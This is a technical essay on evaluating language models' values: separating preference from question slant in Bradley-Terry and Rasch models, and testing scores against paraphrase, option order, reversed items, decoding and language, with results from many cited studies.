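Penalties have legitimate uses in ranking models. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, which describes how a public chatbot leaderboard is calculated, uses one to prevent overfitting and make the solution unique. ValueArena (2026), which ranks models on traits such as sarcasm and goodness, uses one to fix the overall level of the scores and to steady them when a model has very lopsided results. Fixing the level is harmless because only differences between scores matter. A penalty becomes a problem when it determines how much of a result is attributed to the model's preference and how much to the question's slant, because that split is what the evaluator wanted to measure.

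*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result for language models that judge answers. Such judges often prefer elaborate answers, so researchers add a term for elaboration and treat the remaining scores as quality. But each answer is either elaborate or terse, so raising the quality of every elaborate answer and lowering the elaboration term by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged.

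This was checked on 48 sets of real verdicts by moving the elaboration term and refitting everything else. To four decimal places, the fit got no worse, even with 26 times as many comparisons. An evaluator of values can run the same check by fixing γ at several settings and refitting the θs each time. If the fit is equally good throughout, the data provide no information about γ.

The proof also applies to values if each value is always on the same side of the slant. Suppose a collection sets achievement and power against security and benevolence, and always favours the first two. Even with four different pairings, the evaluator can raise the strengths of achievement and power and lower γ to compensate, without changing any prediction.

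### Designs that separate preference from slant

Xu and colleagues tested a remedy: showing the judge a terse and an elaborate version of the same content, and giving both versions one quality score. The elaboration term then has a definite best estimate. The evidence about it grew from 10.8 to 172.7 nats, a unit of log-likelihood, as the number of contents rose from 8 to 40. About 2 nats are enough to reject a value of a single parameter at the 95% level.

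For values, the equivalent is to ask each question with both slants and keep or drop the two versions together. Adding a neutral version allows the check described earlier. The facts have to stay the same in every version.

The evaluator doesn't strictly need a reversed version of every question, because a chain of contests can also reveal the slant. Suppose achievement beats benevolence, benevolence beats security and achievement beats security, each in 80% of contests, and each time the question favours the winner. Without a slant term, the first two results imply that achievement should beat security 94% of the time. With one, the equations are

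(θ_ach − θ_ben) + γ = 1.39
(θ_ben − θ_sec) + γ = 1.39
(θ_ach − θ_sec) + γ = 1.39

Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives γ = 1.39. All three preferences are then zero, and the model is a mirroring responder, even though nobody reversed any of the questions.

However, this result depends on the assumption that preferences add up along a chain. A model with no tendency to mirror might produce the same three percentages by weighing achievement differently in different contexts. Reversed pairs separate the slant without that assumption, so they are much stronger evidence.

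If doubling the number of questions is impractical, the evaluator can choose at random which value each question favours. Over many questions, each value will then be favoured in about half of the questions it appears in. It's still worth checking this count for each value, and refitting with a larger and a smaller penalty on γ. If the ranking of values changes with the penalty, it isn't reliable evidence about the model.

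Sometimes an evaluator has only one-sided data and must rely on an assumption. Xu and colleagues show that the usual penalty in effect assumes that quality and elaboration are unrelated. When they set up a test so that this was true, the correction raised the share of the five best answers that a small Llama judge identified from 0.50 to 0.82. But in a set of news summaries that people had rated, longer summaries tended to be better, and the correction lowered the share from 0.52 to 0.43.

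The equivalent assumption for values is that the questions don't tend to favour the values the model holds. This could easily be false. The models that wrote the questions for Zhang and colleagues often refused sensitive topics, so questions slanted towards harmful values are probably scarcer. Most of the tested models presumably reject those values too, so with one-sided data a penalised correction would wrongly attribute part of that rejection to the questions' slant.

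### One pull for every question

Using one γ for all questions assumes that every slant is equally strong and that the model follows it equally on every subject. Earlier results make this doubtful. For example, charged liberal prompts moved OpenAI's models more than charged conservative ones did. The strength of the slant in the nudged questions from Zhang and colleagues' data also has not been measured.

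The error can produce false preferences. Suppose a model gives three values, X, Y and Z, equal weight. Questions favouring X pull with a strength of 1.2 and questions favouring Y with a strength of 0.2, perhaps because X is easier to argue for. The shared γ comes out at 0.7. If the evaluator asks only questions that favour X over Z or Y over Z, the results are as follows:

| Value | Wins against Z | Log-odds | After subtracting 0.7 | Corrected estimate for a neutral question |
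|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 77% | 1.2 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Y | 55% | 0.2 | −0.5 | 38% |

The true figure is 50% for both. The correction has removed the average slant, but the difference between the slants still affects the ranking. If the evaluator also asks an equal number of questions with the opposite slants, X wins 77% of one kind and 23% of the other, which averages to 50%, or no preference, whatever the value of γ. Balancing the questions therefore keeps the slants from distorting the ranking even when the assumption of a single γ is wrong, as long as the two slants in each pair are equally strong.

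A separate γ for every pair of values would avoid the assumption, but a collection with thousands of values has too few data to estimate them all. A compromise is to give each value its own pull but penalise large departures from the average. Values with many questions can then depart from it, while values with few stay close to it.

*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) deals with a similar choice for a judge that compares items on several features and may prefer whichever item it sees first. The paper uses one shared order coefficient in its main model and estimates a separate one for each feature only to audit the judge. An evaluator of values could do the same and report which values have a pull far from the average.

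### The rankings on the Alignment Forum

Tim fitted the corrected model to the 43,960 questions from Zhang and colleagues, which gave one ranking of 3,302 values for each language model. Copyright protection ranked very high for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not for Grok-4. "Manipulation" and "moral disregard" ranked near the bottom for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and "customer service orientation" ranked near the top for GPT-4.1-mini. These results match the models' informal reputations, which is encouraging, but such matches are easy to find in a list of 3,302 labels.

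Each question involves two values, so a value appears in about 27 contests on average. Even if the evaluator knew the opponents' strengths exactly, the standard error of a θ based on 27 evenly matched contests would be about 0.38. Two such values would have to differ by about 1.1 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The top and bottom of the rankings are therefore more reliable than the order in the middle.

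To test the rankings, Tim fitted the model 50 times on a random 90% of the questions and used the θs to predict the winners in the remaining 10%, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Model | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 88.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 85.6% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o3 | 62.6% |
| o4-mini | 62.4% |

The high figures show that these models favour some labelled values over others quite consistently, at least on questions of this kind. The low figures are harder to interpret, because a model might score 62% if its preferences are weak, the labels are noisy, or it follows the question's slant. For the mirroring responder in the table above, θs alone would predict 50% of the winners, and adding γ would raise this to 80%. Reporting the accuracy with and without the slant term would show how much of each model's behaviour the slant explains.

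Selecting scenarios with high disagreement may also have helped the two leaders. Zhang and colleagues found that Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the most likely to answer very differently from nearly all the other models. Grok often complied when others held back, and Claude often refused requests that others treated as harmless. A general tendency to comply or refuse would repeatedly favour the same labels, which could by itself make both models predictable. It might also explain the negative correlation Tim found between Claude's and Grok's rankings.

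A random split is also a fairly easy test, because one version of a scenario can be in the training data while another version, with the same two values, is in the test data. Holding out all versions of a scenario together would be a stricter test of the rankings. ValueArena acknowledges a related weakness in its error estimates. It resamples individual judgements rather than scenarios, so a single scenario that favours one model can distort the result without widening the interval.

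Tim also checked whether the rankings hold in longer conversations, using Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one AI agent questions another model over several turns. Claude Opus 4.5 picked 20 pairs of values for which the rankings predicted clear preferences and large differences between models. The agent held four conversations per pair with each of four models, all of which had high held-out accuracy. A grader scored both values from 1 to 10.

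Within each model, the value with the higher θ won more often than chance. This pattern was weakest for GPT-4.1-mini, probably because its θs were closer together. Its θ for "dramatic craft" was 1.73 higher than its θ for "narrative restraint", which predicts that dramatic craft wins 85% of neutral contests. The gap for Grok-4 was 7.10, which predicts over 99.9%. Comparisons between models were less reliable. The rankings predicted which of two models would lean further towards a value for some pairs but not others.

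The agreement is useful evidence, because rankings produced only by the original wording would probably not carry over to new conversations. But 20 pairs is a small sample, and the selection favoured large gaps. The agent was also told which values to probe, and nobody recorded which way its questions leaned. In another experiment, adding a model's favoured values to borderline requests mostly left refusals unchanged.

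Tim names two assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model that may not hold for language models. One is transitivity, meaning that if a model prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Suppose a language model favours achievement over security in questions about careers, security over benevolence in questions about money, and benevolence over achievement in questions about family, each 80% of the time. If the questions are neutral, the best fit gives all three values the same θ and predicts 50% for every pair. The language model then looks indifferent, even though it favours one value 80% of the time in each kind of question.

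The formula also assumes that preferences don't depend on context. Tang, Pan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems* that models' value rankings aren't stable, and that scenarios were the strongest of the methods they used to persuade the models. The slant term accounts for only one kind of context, the direction of the question's wording. The formula still gives each value the same strength whether the question is about careers, money or family, so even a good correction for slant can't fix a ranking that changes with the topic.

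### Item difficulty

Educational testing has a similar problem, because a pupil's mark depends on both the pupil and the exam. Item response models give each its own parameter. In the simplest, the Rasch model, the log-odds that a respondent gets a question right are the respondent's ability minus the question's difficulty. For values, this becomes

log-odds(model m expresses the value on question i) = θ_m − b_i

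where θ_m is the model's readiness to express the value and b_i is how little the question invites it. Suppose one model expresses achievement in 80% of its answers about careers and 50% of its answers about accidents, and another does so in 50% and 20%. The models differ by 1.39 on both questions, and the questions differ by 1.39 for both models. The Rasch model attributes the first difference to the models and the second to the questions.

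Unlike γ, b_i can be estimated without labelling the slant, because it includes the combined effect of the question's topic, slant and wording. However, the evaluator needs several models to answer the same questions, and learns only how they compare with each other. If every model's answers favour achievement, the evaluator can't tell from the Rasch model whether the models share that value or the questions invite those answers.

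Like AdAEM's ranking, the difficulty term doesn't remove differences in how strongly the models mirror the question. The evaluator can add a separate pull for each model, γ_m s_i. But if every question has its own free b_i, the evaluator can estimate only the differences between the models' pulls. Pulls of 0.2 and 1.0 fit the data exactly as well as pulls of 0 and 0.8, because changing each b_i by 0.2 s_i offsets the change in the pulls.

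*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) takes a more flexible approach. It places models and questions on a shared map and adds a term for the distance between them, so different questions can favour different models. The paper deals with right and wrong answers, but if mirroring varies between models, the same kind of map might reveal it without labels for slant.

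Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, used item response models to measure language models' political leanings. They wrote 105 statements on economic and social issues and collected 105 open-ended responses to each from six models: GPT-3.5, a small Llama model, and a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of each that they trained for comparison. Another language model classified each response as one of four levels of agreement or as a refusal to take a stance.

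They then fitted two models, one for whether a response took a stance and one for the direction of that stance. Both include a discrimination parameter, which gives more weight to statements that separate the respondents sharply. The direction model also lets the gap between "agree" and "strongly agree" vary from one statement to another.

Treating refusals separately changed the results considerably. The ordinary GPT-3.5 avoided a stance in 92.55% of its responses and the ordinary Llama model in 55.02%, compared with 0.42% to 12.56% for the versions trained to lean left or right. When the ordinary models did take a stance, their responses fell between those of their left-leaning and right-leaning versions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that ordinary models are less ideological than earlier tests suggested, because many of those tests forced the model to choose an answer.

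That conclusion is reasonable for these two models, but GPT-3.5's direction score rests on about 7% of its responses, and those may come from unusual statements or wordings. The sample is also a problem because the 630 responses Wachter and colleagues count for each statement come from six models, four of which they trained to disagree. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that even tens or hundreds of models can give much less precise estimates of question parameters than large samples of people do. Running the same model 105 times measures its variation well but adds little information about how a statement works for other models.

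### The order of the options

The most common correction of this kind is for a simpler bias, in which a model choosing between two options may prefer the first or the second regardless of their content. The formula is the same as for slant, with s = +1 if A comes first and −1 if B does. *LLMAdBench* (2026) includes such a term in a version of the Bradley-Terry model that also allows ties, and *DSArena* (2026) uses one in its ranking of AI systems for data analysis.

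The order of the answers can have a large effect. In the data of Xu and colleagues, the order term was −2.40 for DeepSeek-chat as a judge, which means the model would choose the second of two equally good answers 92% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the term was +1.42, which means the model would choose the first 81% of the time. The researchers had shown every pair in both orders, so the data were enough to identify this term without a penalty.

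The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation that publishes rankings of the people and countries that models favour, also asks about each pair in both orders. It records a tie if the model's choice changes with the order or if the model refuses to choose. This keeps the order from favouring either side, but a model that always picks the first option gets the same score as one that always refuses. Adding a term for order would preserve that difference, though a constant term may not be the best way to describe the effect. *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a statistical model with two separate positional errors indicated the error rates of six language models better than a Bradley-Terry model with a bias term.

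Option order is the easiest slant to correct because swapping two options reverses it exactly without changing any words. Rewriting a question seldom reverses its slant that well, and swapping the options doesn't correct for the wording. Xu and colleagues showed judges each pair of answers in both orders and took the majority verdict. The judges found the best answers no more often than before, because they still preferred elaborate answers.

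## Testing whether a score is a product of wording

Even a corrected score can depend on details of the question that the correction leaves out. The evaluator can check this by asking about the same matter in another way and comparing the results. If a measured value, or a difference between two models, disappears when the words change, the wording produced it. The usual tests change one thing at a time, because different failures have different causes.

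### Paraphrases, and how many are enough

If a model's answer changes when a question is paraphrased, the model may be sensitive to irrelevant details, or the paraphrase may have changed the question. For example, rewording "Should people overwork for higher pay?" as "Is it a good idea to work very long hours in order to earn more?" changes the question by dropping the word "overwork". Testing several models helps distinguish the two explanations. If nearly all their answers shift in the same direction, the new wording probably has a different slant or meaning, but if they shift in different directions, the wording is mostly adding noise.

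Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) ran an even milder test in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, keeping each question the same and changing only the text around it. They gave 206 World Values Survey questions to open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. One prompt gave a plain instruction, another also began the model's reply with "Certainly! I would select option", and a third included a solved example about which animal lives in water. The table shows the share of questions on which a model's preferred answer differed between two prompts.

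| Model | Answers that changed | After correcting for option letters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9% | 27.0% |
| Falcon 7B | 57.4% | 40.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 33.5% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.2% | 22.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 21.7% | 17.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.6% | 11.7% |

Two random answers to a four-option question would differ 75% of the time, so the small Llama model was closer to answering at random than to answering consistently. The two largest models were much steadier. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may be steadier. For the last column, the researchers rotated the options through every position, estimated how often the model picks each letter regardless of content, and removed that tendency. This helped the small models most, but more than a fifth of their answers usually still changed.

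The usual remedy is to average over many wordings. Suppose two models score 4.2 and 3.8 for achievement on a scale from 1 to 7, and each model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.9 across wordings. With n wordings per model, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.9²/n + 0.9²/n)

With five wordings, the standard error is 0.57. This is larger than the gap of 0.4, so chance could easily produce the gap. With 64 wordings, the standard error is 0.16 and the gap is 2.5 times that, which chance would seldom produce.

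The evaluator can use the same formula to work out how many wordings to write. With 39 wordings per model, a measured gap of 0.4 reaches the usual 95% threshold. But if the true gap is 0.4, the measured gap will fall below that threshold about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.4, the evaluator needs about 80 wordings per model, and about 320 for a gap of 0.2. Fewer are needed if both models get the same wordings and the wordings affect them similarly. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 across wordings, half as many are enough.

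Repeating one wording many times is a poor substitute. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, asked 20 models to choose between two reasonable courses of action in 224 invented situations, and asked most models about each situation 30 times. They used a temperature of 0, a setting at which a model nearly always gives its most probable answer. The number of answers then has to be divided by the design effect,

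1 + ρ(k − 1)

where k is the number of repeats and ρ is how strongly repeated answers agree. The median ρ was 0.985, which gives a design effect of 29.6 for 30 repeats. The 6,750 answers from a typical model were therefore worth about 228 independent ones, or roughly one per situation.

Treating answers about the same situation as independent can make differences look more significant than they are. When Didenko and colleagues compared English and Russian versions of the situations, 12 of 22 differences were statistically significant if every answer counted as independent. Only two were significant if each situation counted once, and neither survived a correction for the number of comparisons.

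Averaging removes random variation but not a slant that all the wordings share. Suppose two models both have a position of 3.7, and all 64 wordings favour achievement, which pulls one model's score up by 0.5 and the other's by 0.1. They score 4.2 and 3.8, and the small standard error makes the gap look like a real difference in values. With 64 wordings that oppose achievement, they would score 3.2 and 3.6, and the ranking would reverse. Only a test that uses wordings on both sides, like the pairs described earlier, can show that the models differ in mirroring and not in position.

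Paraphrasing also has a drawback, because the paraphrases haven't been tested as the original survey questions have. Didenko and colleagues point out that when Nguyen and Ahmad returned to the survey's own wording for their least stable question, its noise-to-signal ratio fell from 1.45 to 0.95. Some instability therefore comes from paraphrases that are worse than the original.

### Option order and reversed statements

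The evaluator can swap the order of two options and count how often the model's choice changes. A model that always picks whichever option comes first changes its choice every time, and one that picks at random does so half the time. A rate well above 50% indicates that the model is choosing by position, while a low rate means that it is choosing mostly by content.

Shen and colleagues reversed the order of the survey's options and, separately, replaced their letter labels with others, such as numbers. Both changes affected the answers, even after averaging over the three prompts. The models most sensitive to changes in the prompt were also the most sensitive to changes in the options, with a correlation of 0.90 when the researchers read the answer from the probability of each letter. So a model that fails either the prompt test or the options test will probably fail the other.

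Wording can also affect models' responses to moral dilemmas. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change models' responses. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements, which had not allowed for such effects, could not be upheld.

Reversing a statement is a more demanding test than swapping options, because the model has to reverse its answer to stay consistent. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff applied this test to 56 models in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026), using a 300-item personality questionnaire that 20,993 people had also answered. About half the items state a trait ("I worry about things") and the rest state its opposite ("I keep my cool").

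As with the reverse-keyed items described earlier, comparing answers to the two kinds of item separates the trait from a habit of answering high or low regardless of content. If respondents differ mainly in their traits, their average answers to the two kinds should correlate negatively, since an anxious person scores high on one and low on the other. The correlation should be positive if respondents differ mainly in their habits.

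| | Correlation between the two averages | Share of differences due to habit |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.69 to −0.82 | 9–16% |
| Models | +0.61 to +0.81 | 81–90% |

The ranges cover five personality traits. The share is (1 + r)/2, where r is the correlation, so r = 0.68 gives 84%.

This share describes differences between models, so it can be high even when the habit is small. Suppose two models have traits of 3.9 and 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, and habits of −0.3 and +0.3. The habit then accounts for 90% of the variance between them, although both clearly have the trait. Most of the 56 models, however, had estimated traits close to the midpoint, so they don't fit this example. Five of the models gave the same number to every item.

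Meyer and colleagues looked at 29 scales and tasks measuring personality or willingness to take risks. The more evenly a scale mixed regular and reversed items, the less consistent the models' answers looked, with a correlation of −0.95 across the scales (−0.41 for people). On scales with few or no reversed items, Cronbach's α was between 0.85 and 0.96, which researchers would normally take as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced scales, it fell to around zero or below. A high α can therefore come entirely from a tendency to answer high or low regardless of what the items say.

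Leaving out the reversed items that contain a negation changed the correlations by at most 0.08, so overlooked negations don't explain these results. A shared tendency to agree doesn't explain them either, because some models leaned towards high answers and others towards low ones.

The problem is smaller in more capable models. The habit averaged 0.23 in the ten commercial models and 0.48 in the open ones, compared with 0.09 in people. The commercial models included GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.2, tested in spring 2026. The habit was stronger on risk (0.51) than on personality (0.30), perhaps because models have seen more personality tests in training. The study gives good reason to reverse the items in a value questionnaire, but it didn't cover values, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be there.

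### Answer format and forced choice

Shen and colleagues compared three ways to read a model's answer to a multiple-choice question: the probability of each option letter, the probability of the whole option ("A. Strongly agree"), and the letters the model chose across ten freely written answers. The probability of the whole option was the most stable measure overall. Freely written answers were no more stable than option-letter probabilities when the prompt changed, although earlier work had suggested they would be.

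Small technical choices can affect results more than the choice of method. Language models process text in chunks called tokens, and "A" with a space before it is a different token from "A" without one. For some models, reading the probability of one token instead of the other changed more than half of the answers. Answers that result from reading the wrong token are the evaluator's mistake and are not evidence about the model's values.

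Stability alone doesn't make a method good. Shen and colleagues point out that a procedure that gave every option the same probability would pass every stability test and measure nothing. They therefore checked whether the answers still responded to relevant information. When they told the models which country to answer for, the answers moved closer to that country's survey results in nearly every case, though for some models the written answers moved much less than the probabilities did.

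Most questionnaires also force the model to choose. Röttger and colleagues had raised this problem by 2024 in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, which Libovický cites among the papers showing that formats such as multiple choice strongly influence models' answers. To test for this, researchers can ask again and let the model decline or take a middle position. If the preference disappears, the forced score may still predict what the model does when it has to choose, but it is a poor guide to what the model tells users who don't force a choice.

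The evidence on forced choice is mixed. Didenko and colleagues cite a study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues in which models' survey answers approached random choice after adjustment for order and labels. They also report a spot check in which five of six free answers from GPT-4 were balanced. But they cite Moore and colleagues (2024) as finding that models answered value questions relatively consistently across multiple-choice and open-ended versions.

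How the evaluator counts refusals can decide the result. Shen and colleagues divide an answer without a valid choice equally among the options. If a model declines eight times out of ten and picks the first of four options twice, that option gets 0.2 + 0.8/4 = 0.4 and the others get 0.2 each, which looks like a weak preference. If the evaluator drops the refusals, the first option gets 1.0 and the preference looks absolute. It is better to report the refusal rate separately, especially for models that rarely take a stance, like the GPT-3.5 that Wachter and colleagues tested.

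### Decoding method

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and the decoding method chooses among them. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. If a model has a 60% chance of answering 2 on a ten-point scale and a 40% chance of answering 7, greedy decoding gives 2, while the average of many samples is about 4.

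Libovický gave 143 survey questions to four small models, asking either for a number alone or for reasoning followed by a number. The table gives the mean squared difference between each model's answers and the average American's, with all answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For comparison, the United States and Britain differ by 0.009, and Germany and Iran by 0.069.

| Model | Number only, greedy | Number only, sampled | Reasoning, greedy | Reasoning, sampled |
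|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

With reasoning, the decoding method alone determines whether Mistral is about as close to Americans as some Western countries are to each other or further away than any of the countries compared. The model closest to Americans is Qwen in the first column, Llama in the third and Mistral in the other two.

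When a score fails this test, the model usually has a spread of answers, and a single method captures only part of it. Sampling the model many times recovers the spread. Libovický found that about 100 samples were needed for a stable squared difference, and several hundred for a measure that compares whole distributions. Most earlier studies had used between one and ten.

Libovický recommends reasoning with sampling, partly for the good reason that it resembles how people use chatbots. But its closer match with human answers doesn't justify choosing it, because the study was meant to measure how closely the models resemble people.

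A model can also match people's average answers without matching the correlations between their answers. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society may tend to hold traditional views about mothers and work. Libovický compared such correlations in the survey with those across repeated runs of a model. Human populations were 0.64 to 0.95 apart on this measure, while the models were 1.1 to 2.1 away from people. Mistral with reasoning and sampling had the best agreement on averages in the table, but its distance on this measure was 1.62 because its answers to different questions were too strongly correlated.

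Rozen and colleagues found that models showed a human-like value structure only with certain prompts, a result that also needs careful interpretation. They ran a 57-item questionnaire 300 times with each of five prompts. The basic prompt gave the model no character to play, so its runs differed only through sampling and whether the items were in their male or female versions. Such runs may contain too little real variation to produce human-like correlations, even if the model's values are coherent.

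The most successful prompt assigned the model a different value each time and produced a human-like pattern. This shows that the model has learned which values go together in people, but not that it holds those values itself, since the prompt supplied them.

### Language

Translating the questions tests whether a score depends on their being in English. If the score changes, the translation may have changed what the questions mean, which a second translator can check. But the model may also favour different values in different languages, perhaps because it learned from different texts in each. In that case, the evaluator should report a score for each language.

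Didenko and colleagues gave eleven models the same situations in English and Russian. They measured the share of choices that favored autonomy and equality over obedience (emancipative values) and the share that favored secular over sacred values. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift between languages was 0.029 on the first measure and 0.036 on the second, and the largest was 0.071. The models' rankings in the two languages correlated at 0.90 on the first measure and 0.79 on the second.

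An earlier study by the same group used short questions about attitudes, and changing the language often made more difference than changing the model. The group attributes the improvement in the new study mainly to describing a concrete situation. That is plausible, but the new study also used different models and measured different values.

### Artefact or stable core

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) separates three assumptions that survey-based comparisons of models with cultures often combine. Stability means that the result belongs to the model and not to the design of the test. Extrapolability means that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others. Steerability means that a prompt can reliably make a model represent a particular culture. The paper concludes that current survey methods have significant limitations. A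 model can satisfy one assumption without satisfying the others, which explains part of the dispute over whether measured values are real.

The largest study supporting stability is by Zhang and colleagues, who gave 106 models 242 items from the World Values Survey, each in the 625 situations described earlier. They report about 31.8 million queries, about twice what one pass through this design requires, perhaps because the models answered both with and without reasoning. They converted the answers to scores on Schwartz's ten values and compared them with the scores of about 95,000 people.

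The leading models formed compact clusters outside the usual human range. The two most different national populations were 0.484 apart, and most models were further than that from every country. About 92% of the squared distance came from a shift in the average and the rest from differences in spread. Of 21 models listed in detail, 11 varied less than any national population. Successive GPT, Qwen and Llama models also formed tighter clusters. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models' answers vary around a stable core of values.

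This is strong evidence that the scores aren't random. However, some of the narrow spread may come from the method, because the formula uses a model's average answer to each item, while each person gave only one answer. The claim that closed commercial models have the most concentrated values also seems to conflict with the results, since their average spread was 0.159, compared with 0.110 for open models.

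A more serious limitation is that the situations varied but the direction of the survey items did not. Suppose 20 items count towards security and 5 count against it. A model that answers 8 out of 10 to everything will get the same high security score in all 625 situations, forming a tight cluster. The formula gives each item a weight of +1 or −1, so the effect of answering everything the same way cancels only for values with equal numbers of positive and negative items. This habit can't easily explain why the situations moved power and hedonism but hardly affected benevolence, so the models were probably responding to some of the content, but it is still unclear how much of the core's position comes from content.

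Didenko and colleagues also report stability, but in the models' rankings rather than their scores. The models chose the emancipative or secular option in 57% of cases when acting as an agent and 80% when judging someone else's behaviour, and the topic made almost as much difference as the role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still ranked first or second on both axes in every role. The middle of the ranking was much less stable. One small model, T-Lite, moved from 19th to 4th on the emancipative axis when the role changed.

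On average, the rankings for two roles correlated at 0.65 on the emancipative axis and 0.35 on the secular one. Each role has its own situations, so even perfectly stable models would reach only about 0.80 and 0.56. The role therefore affects the ranking, but not enough to make it meaningless.

The emancipative or secular option tends to differ from the other in position, length and wording, and none of these comparisons corrects for that. It came second in 129 of the 141 situations where an automatic check could identify it. A model that always picked the second option would score 91% on those situations in any language, and would score high in every role and topic. A pilot study found no large order effects, but no record of its size or results survives. The second option was also slightly longer and contained more cautious phrases. A model that favored cautious wording would look consistently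 emancipative, and its rank would be stable for that reason.

The table compares what these studies varied.

| Study | What changed | Did the slant or direction reverse? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Situation described before the item | No |
| Didenko and colleagues | Role, topic, language, temperature | No |
| Shen and colleagues | Prompt, option order, option labels | No |
| Libovický | Reasoning, decoding, language | No |
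| Meyer and colleagues | Direction of the statement, prompt format, order of the scale | Yes, for personality and risk |

The one study that reversed the direction also found the least stability. Passing the other tests is therefore weak evidence against a shared slant, although this doesn't prove that value scores would collapse in the same way. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) concludes that models have coherent and fairly stable psychological profiles, with personality more stable than symptoms. However, Meyer and colleagues found that the habit of answering high or low is also stable within a model, so stable answers would be expected from either a psychological profile or this habit.

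The two sides may also be describing different things. Zhang and colleagues mainly describe what leading models have in common, while Meyer and colleagues explain why models differ on a questionnaire. If training has given most models similar values, their real differences will be small, and answering habits will account for most of the differences in their scores. The profile the models share could then be partly genuine, even if a ranking of the models based on it was mostly an artefact of those habits. The midpoint traits in Meyer's data are evidence against this for personality, but nobody has run the same test on values at a comparable scale.

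Such a test would take about a twelfth as many queries as one pass through the original design. The evaluator could write a matched reversal of each of the 242 survey items and ask both versions in 25 of the 625 situations, for a total of 12,100 queries per model. If a model's benevolence score stayed high on both versions, a habit of choosing high numbers could not explain it. To detect mirroring, the evaluator would need another pair of versions, one in which a user argues for the value and one in which a user argues against it.

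## Checking the separated score against other behaviour and inside the model

A score can pass every wording test in the previous section and still describe only how the model answers questionnaires. Suppose a model rates achievement highly on a questionnaire, whether the items are phrased for or against it and whatever order they come in. A user then asks whether to take a job with 70-hour weeks, and the model writes about rest and family instead. The questionnaire score is stable, but it is a poor guide to the model's advice.

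An evaluator should therefore check whether the score predicts what the model does in another format, such as choosing between two actions or writing advice. Tim's comparison of value rankings with longer conversations was a small check of this kind. The agreement has to exceed what chance would produce, and the evaluator also needs to know how high it could go, because a noisy test can't agree closely with anything, including a repeat of itself. The standard formula is

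r_observed = r_true × √(R₁ × R₂)

where r_true is the correlation between the two things the tests measure. R₁ and R₂ are the tests' reliabilities, meaning each test's correlation with a repeat of itself. If R₁ is 1 and R₂ is 0.36, two tests of exactly the same thing would correlate at only 0.6.

### Short choices and long answers

Nair and Wang (2026), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, gave language models 1,360 everyday dilemmas in a short and a long format. The dilemmas come from a collection that lists the values behind each of two possible actions, 301 values in all. In the short format, the model only named an action. They treated the values behind each action as a team and rated the values with TrueSkill, so choosing an action raised the ratings of the values behind it.

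In the long format, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with the action it agreed with and the values it found most fitting. GPT-4o labelled the values in each argument. A value scored higher the earlier it first appeared in an answer, and its scores were averaged over the answers that contained it.

The main experiments used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a smaller set of runs added two larger models. The table gives correlations for four models trained to follow instructions, with 10 arguments per answer. The last column shows the results of the formula above, assuming the short choices are free of noise.

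| Model | Long answers with each other | Short choices with long answers | Adjusted for noise in the long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.61 |

The raw correlations overstate the inconsistency, especially for the larger models. The short choices must contain some noise too, so the true figures are probably higher than those in the last column. Even so, a correlation of 0.61 means one set of scores accounts for only 37% of the variation in the other.

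In one dilemma, a computer technician finds illegal content on a client's machine. In the short format, Llama 3 8B consistently chose not to report the client, which put privacy first. Its long answer began with preventing harm, digital responsibility and the duty to act, and mentioned the client's confidentiality only later. Respect for privacy ranked second among the model's values in the short choices, but in the long answers the first argument for it appeared, on average, almost halfway through.

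Both scoring methods have weaknesses that could lower the agreement between them. The long format's score ignores answers in which a value doesn't appear, so a value that the model rarely mentions, but always first, outranks one that it constantly mentions second. The short prompt always lists acting before not acting, so a model that leans towards the first option will seem to favour the values behind acting. Length also matters within the long format, where scores from 5 arguments matched those from 10 or 20 less well than the scores from 10 and 20 matched each other.

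### Stated values and actions

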